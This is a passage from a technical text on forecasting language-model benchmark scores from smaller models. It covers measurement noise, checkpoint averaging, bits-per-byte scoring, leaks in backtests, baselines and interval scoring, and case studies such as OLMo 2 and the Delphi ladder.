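Even a bootstrap that works properly gives too narrow an interval for a future score. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the bootstrap covers uncertainty in the fitted curve but not the spread of a new observation around it. For the five-model example, it would omit the 1 from the bracket. The resulting interval would contain the target's score about 92% of the time at 10²³ FLOP, which is a minor fault, but only 65% of the time at 10²⁰·⁵ FLOP.

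Bryant and Liu propose conformal intervals instead. The forecaster holds out some runs, measures how far the fitted curve misses them, and uses those misses to set the interval's width. The held-out runs should be larger than the fitted ones, because the forecast extrapolates to larger runs. This method can capture errors in the curve's shape as well as noise, provided the curve misses in the same way at the scale being forecast. It also needs many runs, since the standard version can't give a 95% interval with fewer than 19 held out.

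### The error of a perfect forecast

Even a forecaster who knew the target's true average score exactly would miss the measured score, because the measurement has noise of its own. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average size of the miss is

$$\mathrm{E}\,|y-s| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{u}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}\,du = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

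With 1 point of noise, a perfect forecast misses by 0.8 points on average. The forecast from the five small models, whose error has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, misses by 1.7 points on average even when the trend is exactly a straight line.

A single forecast can land very close to the measured score by luck. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perfect forecast lands within 0.1σ of the measured score about 8% of the time, and a poor forecast will sometimes land there too. Luck matters less over many forecasts. For 30 benchmarks with independent noise, a perfect forecaster's average miss would usually be between 0.6σ and 1.0σ. An average well below 0.6σ would suggest that the noise estimate was too high or that the forecaster had seen some of the results.

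The factor of 0.8 depends on scores following a bell curve. If half of all training runs score 0% and half score 30%, the standard deviation is 15 points. Any forecast between the two scores also misses by 15 points on average, and no other forecast has a smaller average error.

Heineman and colleagues looked for such a minimum in forecasts for OLMo 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. On 30 tasks, they compared the forecast error with the noise in the model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.65, so differences in noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error. This is consistent with a minimum but does not establish one, because both quantities are measured relative to the score, so a low score inflates both. Checkpoint noise also leaves out differences between training runs, so the true minimum is probably higher than measured.

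Four tasks, including MMLU and TriviaQA, had similar forecast errors of around 2% to 3% but different amounts of noise in their scores. Heineman and colleagues argue that where the noise is low, an error of this size reflects the forecasting method rather than chance.

### Averaging the last checkpoints

A developer can reduce the noise in a ladder without further training by averaging the scores of several late checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues did this with the last five checkpoints of each small model. For the average score on six mathematics tasks, the forecast's absolute error fell from 11.33 to 2.30 percentage points. The target scored about 17%, so the relative error fell from 65.5% to 13.3%. They averaged the target's checkpoints in both cases, so the entire improvement came from the less noisy ladder.

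This was an unusually good result. Averaging five scores with independent noise would narrow an interval by at most 55%, so luck or an unstable fit must explain part of an 80% fall in one error. The error decreased on 20 of the 30 tasks, and a fair coin would give at least 20 heads in 30 tosses about 5% of the time. The average error over all 30 tasks fell from 1.03 to 0.86 points. On ARC-Challenge, the error hardly changed, from 8.44 to 8.43 points, as one would expect if the method caused it rather than the noise.

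On P1, one version of GSM-Symbolic, averaging increased the error from 27 to 84 points. The target scored about 15%, so the forecast must have risen from about 42% to 99%. The small models probably solved almost none of these problems. Scores near zero provide very little information about how steeply the sigmoid will rise, even after averaging, and a tiny change in them can move the forecast to almost any value.

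Averaging checkpoints does not remove the differences between seeds. If seed noise and checkpoint noise are each 0.8 points and independent, averaging five checkpoints lowers the combined noise from 1.13 to 0.88 points, or by 23%. The developer has to run every test on all five checkpoints. The earlier checkpoints have also had less training, so the average lags behind the final score if the model is still improving. Averaging the target model's checkpoints also changes the quantity being forecast, since developers usually publish the score of one finished model.

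### Scoring the probability of the correct answer

A larger gain can come from replacing right-or-wrong scores with bits per byte. This is the task loss of the two-step method measured with base-2 logarithms:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{correct answer})}{\text{bytes in the answer}}.$$

For example, "carbon dioxide" is 14 bytes long. A model that gives it a probability of 1/128 has a loss of 7 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. If a better model raises the probability to 1/32, the loss falls to 0.36 bits per byte, even if both models still choose "oxygen". Small models can therefore show progress on tasks where their accuracy stays at the floor.

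Heineman and colleagues found that, for the 13-billion-parameter target, relative forecast errors were lower with bits per byte on 73.3% of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Error for the usual score | Error for bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short programs | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH, competition mathematics | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3% | 0.4% |
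| Jeopardy, quiz questions | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 7.6% | 27.8% |

The errors in the middle column vary with the details of the fit. For the same target, Heineman and colleagues give an error of 15.7% on MBPP in an online summary and 11.6% in the experiment on averaging checkpoints. The improvement on MBPP is large compared with these differences, but a gap of a few points on other benchmarks may only reflect how the fit was done.

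The two columns also measure errors in different quantities, which is the method's main drawback. A developer who wants to know how many problems a model will solve still has to convert bits per byte into accuracy. In the full results of Heineman and colleagues, the forecast for GSM8K was off by only 0.024 bits per byte. On a sigmoid with a slope of 1.5, that error would shift the forecast accuracy by nearly 4 points, before counting any error in the sigmoid itself.

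The link between bits per byte and accuracy may also change after pretraining. Bits per byte on a mathematics problem measures how well the model predicts one written solution. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve more problems in its own style without making that solution more probable. A pretraining ladder would not show this change.

Continuous measures are not always steadier than discrete ones. In the ten training runs of Madaan and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K followed the order of the checkpoints fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with only 0.30 for the loss on the correct answer. On HumanEval the continuous measure did better, with 0.98 against 0.79 for the discrete one, so a developer would have to check each benchmark separately.

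### Dropping noisy subtasks

Many benchmarks are averages of subtasks, and leaving out the noisiest can make the average more predictable. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio, which is the largest difference between models divided by the checkpoint noise, after both are scaled by the average score. The 16 best subjects together had a higher ratio than the full benchmark. Using only those subjects also improved how often small models correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for a larger model, by 2.6 percentage points. In their online summary, they report that filtering reduced the forecast error on MMLU by 32%.

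They suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected there by chance, so the evidence is weak. A subject could also rank low because all the models had similar scores on it.

A forecast for 16 subjects covers only part of MMLU, so anyone who needs the full score must also predict the other 41. If the chosen subjects are of average size, they contain about 3,900 of the 14,042 questions. For a model near 50%, the binomial standard error would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 points, which matters to a forecaster interested in general ability. Choosing the subjects by their results on one group of models also makes the improvement look larger than it is likely to be on another group.

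A benchmark with more questions can still have a less stable score. Heineman and colleagues generated about 33,000 questions with AutoBencher, which uses a language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles. Scores on the full set varied more between checkpoints than scores on just 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions.

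## What makes a backtest on later models honest

A curve that fits small models closely can still miss the score of a larger one, so a test of a forecasting method has to compare its forecasts with scores that were not used to make them.

In-sample fit shows only that a curve can describe past scores, because the forecaster fits the curve to all of them. In a backtest, the forecaster hides the later models' scores, fits the curve to the earlier ones and compares the forecasts with the hidden scores. This is much better evidence, but whoever runs a backtest already knows how the later models turned out, and that knowledge can influence the method. Publishing a forecast before the result is known rules out that influence, so an advance forecast is the strongest of the three tests.

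In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live tests the gold standard for evaluating language models that forecast world events. But a live test can take months or years, so researchers mostly use backtests. A single published forecast can also come true by luck, so a careful backtest with many results may be a better guide to a method's typical error.

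Testing outside the fitted data also helps in choosing a method. *Sliding simulation*, a paper on time series, chose among several methods by their accuracy on held-out data instead of their fit to past data. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a forecasting contest, this approach beat the contest's best method by a large margin.

### Two growth curves fitted to the same models

A dispute about the speed of AI progress shows how little in-sample fit can settle. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. In 2025 it reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means exponential growth in the horizon itself. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*,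 fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{e^z}{1+e^z},$$

where *h* is the horizon, *d* the release date and γ the ceiling. The fitted curve stops accelerating on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That gap is weak evidence for a plateau. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and her colleagues also fitted the sigmoid by minimising the same error used in this comparison, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm. Ge and her colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that all their estimates, like METR's, are in-sample. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have a rigorous forecast.

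A backtest on the same 15 models would have struggled too. Well before the bend, σ(*z*) is almost equal to *e^z*, so the sigmoid becomes

$$h \approx \gamma e^{\delta_2}\,e^{\delta_1 d},$$

which is an exponential. Early models can determine the product γ*e*^δ₂ but not the ceiling γ by itself. Ten of the 15 models came out before 2025, and a sigmoid fitted to those ten would probably have left the ceiling very uncertain. The paper's more elaborate model, which multiplies separate sigmoids for basic ability and reasoning, gives projections similar to METR's until about July 2026. Only models released after that can clearly separate the two.

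### An expanding window, step by step

The table shows a backtest on eight invented models. The method fits a straight line to score against release date, and each error is the forecast minus the score, in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Score | Models fitted | Forecast | Error | Error of repeating the last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 30 | – | – | – | – |
| B | April 2024 | 34 | – | – | – | – |
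| C | July 2024 | 37 | A–B | 38.0 | +1.0 | −3 |
| D | October 2024 | 43 | A–B | 42.0 | −1.0 | −9 |
| E | January 2025 | 45 | A–D | 46.5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| F | April 2025 | 52 | A–D | 50.7 | −1.3 | −9 |
| G | July 2025 | 53 | A–F | 55.1 | +2.1 | −1 |
| H | October 2025 | 55 | A–F | 59.3 | +4.3 | −3 |

The forecaster sorts the models by date and divides them into four pairs. In the first round, the forecaster draws a line through A and B to forecast C and D. The forecaster then reveals those two scores, fits a new line to all four models and forecasts E and F. In the last round, the forecaster uses a line fitted to the first six models to forecast G and H. The average absolute error over the six forecasts is 1.9 points. A line fitted to all eight models would have missed the same six scores by 1.2 points on average, so in-sample fit makes the method look more accurate than it was.

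This procedure is called an expanding window because the fitted data grow each round. A single split is simpler, but Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that one outlier or sudden shift can then make a poor method look better than a good one. In the example, testing only the last round would have favored repeating the last score (an average miss of 2.0 points) over the line (3.2 points). Tashman (2000) recommends moving the cutoff forward, re-estimating the parameters each time and using several test periods.

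With a rolling window, the forecaster instead drops the oldest models as new ones arrive. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, consider the expanding window a good choice for short series, and according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer it for such series. However, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that predictions of a model's future performance became less accurate as the evaluations behind them aged, and warns that pooling old and new results can even reverse rankings. In the example, dropping the oldest models would have made the forecasts worse. A line through C to F alone is steeper and gives forecasts of 56.0 for G and 60.7 for H.

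A forecaster who tries several window lengths and reports the best one has used the hidden scores to choose the length. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, developed tests that account for this choice. *Greykite* (2022), a paper on forecasting software, recommends test periods the same length as the forecasts people will use. The example tests forecasts three and six months ahead, so it gives little reason to trust the line two years ahead.

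### Leaks that survive a date split

A leak occurs when a forecast in a backtest uses information that nobody had at the cutoff. Hiding later scores from the fitting software prevents only the most obvious leaks.

The choice of curve can leak information even if the software has no access to the hidden scores. Anyone who knows that progress slowed after model F will tend to pick a curve that flattens, and that curve will do well in the last round. Comparing many methods can also make a forecast look better than it is. If six methods are equally accurate, and chance shifts their measured average errors independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best one will look 0.6 points more accurate than it is, on average. Paleka and colleagues describe this as a winner's curse. A forecaster can limit this bias by choosing the method on the early rounds and scoring it once on the last.

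Capability indexes, such as the first principal component of many benchmark scores, depend on which models go into them. Suppose the early models all score near zero on a hard mathematics test, while the later ones range from 10% to 90%. An index built from the early models alone gives the test almost no weight, but one built from all the models may give it the largest weight. The early models' index values then depend on the later models, which the backtest is supposed to hide. If the index includes the target benchmark, it also contains some of the scores being predicted. Pimpale and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating the component only from models available at the cutoff and leaving out the benchmark they predict. Hewamalage and her co-authors warn against the same mistake in time series, where analysts sometimes smooth or rescale a whole series before splitting it into training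 and test data.

Elo ratings can change after the cutoff. When a new model joins the rating pool, users' votes between it and older models can change the older models' ratings, so a 2024 model's rating downloaded in 2026 may contain information from 2025. Databases of company accounts have a similar fault. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer give the original figures. A forecaster needs archived ratings from the cutoff date and, for benchmarks that were later corrected, the scores as they stood on that date. The forecaster should also check when each score was produced, because an old model may have been tested only after the cutoff.

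Backtests usually cover benchmarks that people still use. Developers tend to drop tests that every model passes, and may never adopt tests that no model can do. The benchmarks still in use are therefore likely to show steady, moderate progress, and nobody could have known at the cutoff which ones would remain. To avoid this bias, the forecaster should start from the benchmarks in use at the cutoff and report how many later stopped receiving new scores.

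The choice of target models needs similar care. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) prevented hand-picking by fixing a rule in advance, which admitted reasoning-era models up to GPT-5.1 with more than 20 known scores. It used only older models to predict each target. However, the rule counts scores in the final dataset, so it may favour models that people kept testing. The method also needs some of the target's own scores. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12.0 points with one known score and 3.7 with ten. These results therefore don't show how well anyone could forecast a model that has no scores yet.

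Questions about dates leak information in a less obvious way. A backtest in October 2026 can ask when models first reached 90% on a benchmark only if some model has already done so, so every answer falls before October 2026. This favours methods that predict fast progress. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset of world events were trivial for anyone who knew they had already been settled. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked. For benchmarks, this means forecasting the score on a fixed date instead of when models will reach a given score.

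Later models may also have trained on the test questions. The hidden models in a backtest usually had more opportunity to do so than the fitted ones, because more time had passed since the questions were written. If memorised answers raise the hidden models' scores by 8 points, a forecast that overstates their ability by 8 points will seem more accurate than a perfect one. Testing the models on new questions of the same kind, which none of them has seen, would help to show how much memorisation raised their scores.

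If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may include information about the later models. Developers publish training cutoff dates, but Paleka and colleagues consider them unreliable and instead treat a model's release date as the strict limit on what its parameters can contain.

### Record scores and overlapping windows

Frontier forecasts predict the best score at each date, and that score is partly luck. If five equally able models come out in one quarter and each score has 2 points of noise, the highest score will be, on average, 2.3 points above the models' true score. With ten models, it will be 3.1 points above. More releases can therefore raise the record even if models don't become more able. A lucky record also stays in the data until another model beats it.

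The test is also biased if it counts only hidden models that set records, as Pimpale and colleagues did when they backtested complete methods. Suppose model G in the example had scored 50 instead of 53. The line's forecast of 55.1 would have been 5.1 points too high, but the test would have left G out because F had already scored 52. Forecasting the highest published score on a named date avoids this problem, because that score exists even if no new model sets a record. Rerunning the record holder with new random seeds would also remove the luck that came from sampling its answers.

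Backtests often contain fewer independent tests than forecasts because the forecast periods overlap. Suppose a forecaster has 12 quarters of data and makes a one-year forecast every quarter, starting at the end of the fourth. This gives five forecasts but covers only two separate years. Neighbouring forecasts share three of their four quarters, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75 if the unpredictable changes in each quarter are independent and have the same variance. The variance of the average of the five errors is 60% of the variance of a single error. For estimating whether the method is too high or too low on average, the five forecasts therefore give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

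Adding more benchmarks to a backtest helps less than it seems to, because they all test the same models. Reasoning models, released from September 2024 onward, could raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and a method that failed to anticipate them would be wrong on all of those benchmarks for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend several test periods, each with its own cutoff, so that a single event affects only one of them. The short history of frontier language models limits how many such periods are available.

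### Hiding models by date or by compute

In the example, the forecaster hides later models. A developer with a model ladder hides larger ones, which is a different test. Suppose the score of every model is exactly

$$40 + 10\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{24}}\right) + 6t,$$

where *C* is training compute in FLOP and *t* is the number of years since the start of 2024. The last term represents better training recipes. If a forecaster fits a compute curve to models from the start of 2024 and hides the largest, the forecasts will be perfect. For models released two years later, the same curve will be 12 points too low.

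A trend over release dates can fail in the opposite way. If the compute of leading models grows tenfold every two years, and their scores rise by 5 points a year from compute and 6 from better recipes, a straight line over dates will forecast later leading models perfectly. But it will be 20 points too high for a model released at the same time with a hundredth of their compute.

A ladder forecast has to pass only the compute test if the developer keeps the recipe fixed, but a forecast for next year's models has to pass the date test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits compute-based limits on performance to earlier generations of models, checks them on later ones, and finds that the limit for mathematical reasoning keeps rising. Later public models often use more compute too, so splitting models by date can mix the two tests. To separate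 them, a forecaster can compare models with similar compute from different years, and models with different compute from the same year.

### Beating the last known score

An average error of 1.9 points may be no better than a very simple method would achieve. The usual baseline in forecasting is to repeat the last known value. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that on a random walk, where each change is pure chance, this is the best possible forecast, and any method that beats it was lucky. They also advise against judging forecasts by eye. A baseline that updates after every result follows the true curve closely on a plot, with a slight lag, and so looks more accurate than it is.

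Forecasters often report skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the method's error to the baseline's error. In the eight-model example, a baseline that repeats the last score has an average error of 4.5 points, so the line's skill is 1 − 1.9/4.5, or about 0.59. But this baseline is easy to beat when scores keep rising. A harder one adds the average past gain per quarter to the last score, and its average error is 2.3 points. The line's skill against that baseline is only 0.19, and this figure comes from six forecasts that are not independent.

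*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as forecasters on 682 public training runs, using the last value as the baseline. Each forecaster was given the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and had to predict the rest of the curve. These curves show training loss or reward, not benchmark scores. The paper also tested forecasts of research agents' progress, measured as the best score an agent has reached so far on a task. In the table, zero means that a forecast was no better than repeating the last value.

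| Curve | Skill of the best language model | Skill of the best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Mixed runs by individual users | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Progress of a single research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |

On smooth loss curves, the best language model's error was about a third of the baseline's, though a curve-fitting method given no information about the experiment did almost as well. Results on reward curves were uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a skill of 0.65 on fine-tuning losses but −0.15 on rewards, where its typical error was 15% larger than the baseline's. Neither of the two language models tested on single research agents did better than a forecast that repeated the last value. An agent's best score often stays flat for long stretches, and the models forecast gains that did not occur.

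In the same study, a predictor trained on past runs had a skill of 0.79 when information leaked from runs in the same sweep as the test run, which differed only in settings the developer had deliberately varied. Its skill fell to 0.28 when Zhao, Li and colleagues held out the whole sweep. A date split on released models could leak in a similar way if variants of one base model fall on both sides of the cutoff.

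### Scoring intervals and noisy results

Average error measures only the central forecast. Testing the prediction intervals also requires measuring their coverage, the share of results that fall inside them. About 90% of results should fall inside 90% intervals, but checking this takes many results. If the six results in the example were independent, correct 90% intervals would contain all of them 53% of the time, and intervals with a true coverage of only 70% would do so 12% of the time. Even with 100 independent results, the measured coverage of correct 90% intervals has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

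Coverage alone rewards wide intervals, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the score. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities. Someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but has not identified any likely winner. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from *l* to *u* with stated coverage 1 − α,

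$$\text{score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0),$$

and lower is better. For a 90% interval, each point outside costs 20. If the measured score is 62%, an interval from 50% to 60% gets 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, and one from 45% to 65% gets 20. If the measured score is 57%, the narrower interval wins by 10 to 20.

Noise in the measured score *y* affects all these measures. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent of the forecast *ŷ*, then

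$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big] = \mathrm{E}\big[(\hat y-s)^2\big]+\sigma^2,$$

where *s* is again the target's average score over repeated training and testing. A forecaster can therefore estimate the method's own error by subtracting the noise variance. A root-mean-square miss of 3 points with 2 points of noise leaves √(9 − 4), or 2.2 points. With few results the difference can be negative, which may mean only that the forecasts were lucky. Average absolute errors do not allow this subtraction.

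Noise also makes a skilled method's advantage over the baseline look smaller. Suppose a method's mean squared error without noise is 4 and the baseline's is 16. Noise with a variance of 4 raises these to 8 and 20, so the method's error appears to be 40% of the baseline's instead of 25%.

Yes-or-no forecasts are especially sensitive to noise near the threshold. If a model's true average is 69% and the noise is 2 points, its measured score will exceed 70% about 31% of the time. A forecaster who knew the true average should forecast 31%, because a confident "no" would be wrong almost a third of the time.

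## Forecasts within one training recipe, set against noise

Noise should account for the largest share of a forecast's error when a developer keeps the training recipe fixed, because little else changes between the small models and the target model. Checking this requires each forecast's error and the noise in the target model's score, but the best-known early forecasts were published without either.

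### GPT-4 and Llama 3

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described a forecast for HumanEval, the test of 164 short programs, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It did not forecast the usual score. OpenAI fitted

$$-\mathrm{E}_P\big[\ln(\text{pass rate on } P)\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where the average runs over the problems *P*, and *C* is compute. The logarithm gives hard problems more weight. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average pass rate as one that solves them 90% and 10% of the time, but the quantity on the left is 0.69 for the first and 1.20 for the second. An accurate forecast of this quantity therefore does not translate into an accurate forecast of the score.

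OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and published a chart for the third-easiest group, which had about 25 problems if the groups were equal in size. OpenAI called this forecast very accurate and the other five almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It published no repeat runs, and it withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute. Outsiders cannot calculate what the error on HumanEval as a whole would have been, or compare it with noise.

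Meta reported in 2024 that it had used the two-step method to forecast the flagship Llama 3 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge. For the second step it added models from the older Llama 2 family, which had different training data and a different tokenizer, so the forecast was not strictly within one recipe. Meta showed the result on a chart and described the forecast as a slight underestimate, but gave no interval or measure of noise. ARC-Challenge was also easier to forecast because a model this strong scores near the flat top of the sigmoid.

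### Error and noise on ten tasks

Bhagia and colleagues used a ladder of 16 small models to forecast the scores of a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model, and they published both the noise and the forecast error. They measured noise as the standard deviation of scores across the last ten checkpoints of one of their largest ladder models. The table gives noise as a percentage of that model's average score and error as a percentage of the target model's score.

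| Task | Noise | Error, 7B target | Error, 13B target | 7B error ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.25% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 5.6 |
| MMLU | 0.28% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 4.6 |
| PIQA | 0.31% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.55% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 7.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.61% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 15 |
| Social IQa | 0.61% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.3 |
| WinoGrande | 0.77% | 8.9% | – | 12 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.00% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 17 |
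| OpenBookQA | 2.51% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 4.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.86% | 1.8% | – | 0.6 |

Prediction error was only partly related to noise. The three least noisy tasks all had small errors, and every task with an error above 5% had noise above 0.6%. But BoolQ was the noisiest task and had one of the smaller errors, while ARC-Easy and Social IQa were equally noisy and had very different errors. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between noise and the 7B error is only about 0.2, though it rises to about 0.6 without BoolQ.

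Bhagia and colleagues report a much stronger correlation of 0.82, but between different quantities, namely the noise in the task loss and the error of the second step alone, when the forecaster already knows the target's actual loss. Most of this correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest second-step error, at 23.7%. Among the other nine tasks, the correlation is about 0.3.

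A small error in the full forecast can also come from two larger errors that happen to cancel. For BoolQ, the predicted loss was off by 11.4% and the second step by 4.3%, but the full forecast was off by 1.8%. For ARC-Challenge, the two steps' errors of 7.0% and 7.6% compounded to 16.9%.

Bhagia and colleagues excluded BoolQ and WinoGrande from their headline averages as too noisy, leaving eight tasks. The average absolute error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, the error was below 2 points for both targets. They later used the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter model and got larger errors, though the less noisy tasks again had smaller errors than the others.

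If noise in the target's score were the only source of error, the ratios in the last column would average 0.8. Nine of the ten are above 3. The noise figures come from a small model, though, so the target's noise could be higher or lower. The noise figures also leave out differences between training seeds.

The recipe also differed slightly between the ladder models and the targets. The targets had proportionally narrower feed-forward layers. The 7B run stopped before its planned end, and the developers finished it with a short extra stage that lowered the learning rate faster. These small changes could add to the method's error without adding any noise.

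### Thirty tasks and the proposed bound

Heineman and colleagues measured noise in the target itself, which is a better test. They forecast the scores of OLMo 2 13B on 30 tasks from an extended version of the same ladder, and found a correlation of 0.65 between noise and error. They also pointed to four tasks with errors of around 2% to 3%, and attributed the error on the less noisy ones to the forecasting method.

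Their full results support this argument for only two of the four tasks.

| Task | Error | Noise in the target | Error ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.9% | 0.23% | 12 |
| MMLU | 3.3% | 0.59% | 5.6 |
| Social IQa | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| MBPP+, short programs with stricter tests | 33.1% | 5.6% | 5.9 |

The forecast errors for TriviaQA and MMLU are about 3%, far more than their checkpoint noise. The error for Social IQa is below 2% and well within the noise. The error for MBPP+ is more than ten times the figure in the main text, probably because the two figures come from different fits.

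The same comparison is possible for 29 of the 30 tasks. The median ratio of error to noise is 5.9. If noise were the only source of error, about 95% of the tasks would have a ratio below 2, but only five do. Including seed noise would lower the ratios somewhat. If seeds added as much noise as checkpoints do, three more tasks would fall below 2. For noise alone to explain the median ratio, the total noise would have to be almost nine times the checkpoint noise.

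The correlation of 0.65 is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on the units. Across the 29 tasks, the correlation is about 0.8 when the figures are expressed as percentages of the model's score, but about 0.3 when they are converted to percentage points. Percentage points are imperfect too, because scores near zero cannot vary much, but a relationship that depends this heavily on the units is weak evidence about causes.

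Even a strong correlation would not show that noise in the target model's score caused the forecast errors. A benchmark with few or badly written questions gives noisy scores for every model, including the small ones used to fit the curve, so the curve is less reliable too. Mathematics and programming tasks have high checkpoint noise, but small models also solve almost none of them, and that alone can ruin a forecast.

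The conjecture that noise bounds the error holds for an average over many forecasts, but not for a single task. On HumanEval+, which adds stricter tests to HumanEval, the error fell to 0.16% after Heineman and colleagues averaged the ladder's checkpoints, although the target's noise was 4.5%. Even a perfect forecast would rarely come that close, but one or two such small errors are unsurprising among 30 tasks. The distance between the error and the bound matters in practice, and for most of these forecasts the error was far above the bound.

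The two studies used the two-step method to forecast the same 13-billion-parameter model, so comparing them shows how much a single forecast error depends on the fit.

| Task | Error in Bhagia and colleagues | Error in Heineman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 17.5% | 13.0% |

The second study used a ladder of 25 models instead of 16, which made the MMLU forecast worse. Noise of about 0.6% in the target cannot account for the difference. Someone who read only the first study would have concluded that the method predicts MMLU almost perfectly. The ARC-Challenge forecast was poor in both studies, so a fault in the method is the more likely explanation there.

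### The Delphi ladder

The small models scored well enough to show a trend on all these tasks except some of the mathematics and programming ones. The Delphi ladder, a series of openly released models that Held introduced in 2026, is a harder case. In *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300× past the fit*, he used models with about 300 times less compute to forecast the largest model's loss to within 0.2%. Within each set of three repeated runs by Agrusa and colleagues, the final losses differed by at most 0.064%. Those were different models, but the Delphi forecast's error was probably not much larger than a few times the seed noise.

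Accuracy was harder to forecast. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP solved only 0.5% to 2% of the problems, while the largest, with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9%. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) held out this largest model in *Hinted Scaling Laws* and fitted a standard sigmoid to the models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. The forecast was 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when they included models up to 10²² FLOP, and too high when they used only the three smallest models. Many different curves fit scores this close to zero about equally well.

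The two-step method did not solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted bits per byte on the worked solutions, then converted it to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to the small models. The forecast was nearly a flat line at zero, with an error of 16 to 24 points, because the small models' scores still showed no rise for the sigmoid to fit. Held had avoided this by fitting the second step to eleven stronger models from outside the ladder, much as Meta used Llama 2. That works only if somebody has already released models stronger than the target, which a frontier developer cannot count on. Even with those models, small errors in the predicted bits per byte caused large errors in accuracy, because the target was near the steepest part of the sigmoid.

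### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the problems easier by adjustable amounts until the small models could solve some of them. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides some of its words.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. The software multiplies the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens by the hint level *H* and adds them to the tested model's own scores.

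They then fitted one curve to all models and hint levels together:

$$Acc = \max\!\big(F,\; L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\big).$$

Here *C* is the logarithm of compute, σ is the S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, *L* and *A* are its lower and upper ends after rescaling, and *F* is a floor for models that have not yet started to improve. More help and compute both move a model along the same S-curve, so the hinted scores of small models show how steeply accuracy will rise. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

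The hint has to reveal differences between models that all score zero without it. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a useless hint that replaces the model's answer with the correct one in a share *H* of cases. Accuracy is then *H* + (1 − *H*) × the unhinted accuracy, which adds no information to the unhinted score. A partial solution works better because a slightly stronger model can make more use of it.

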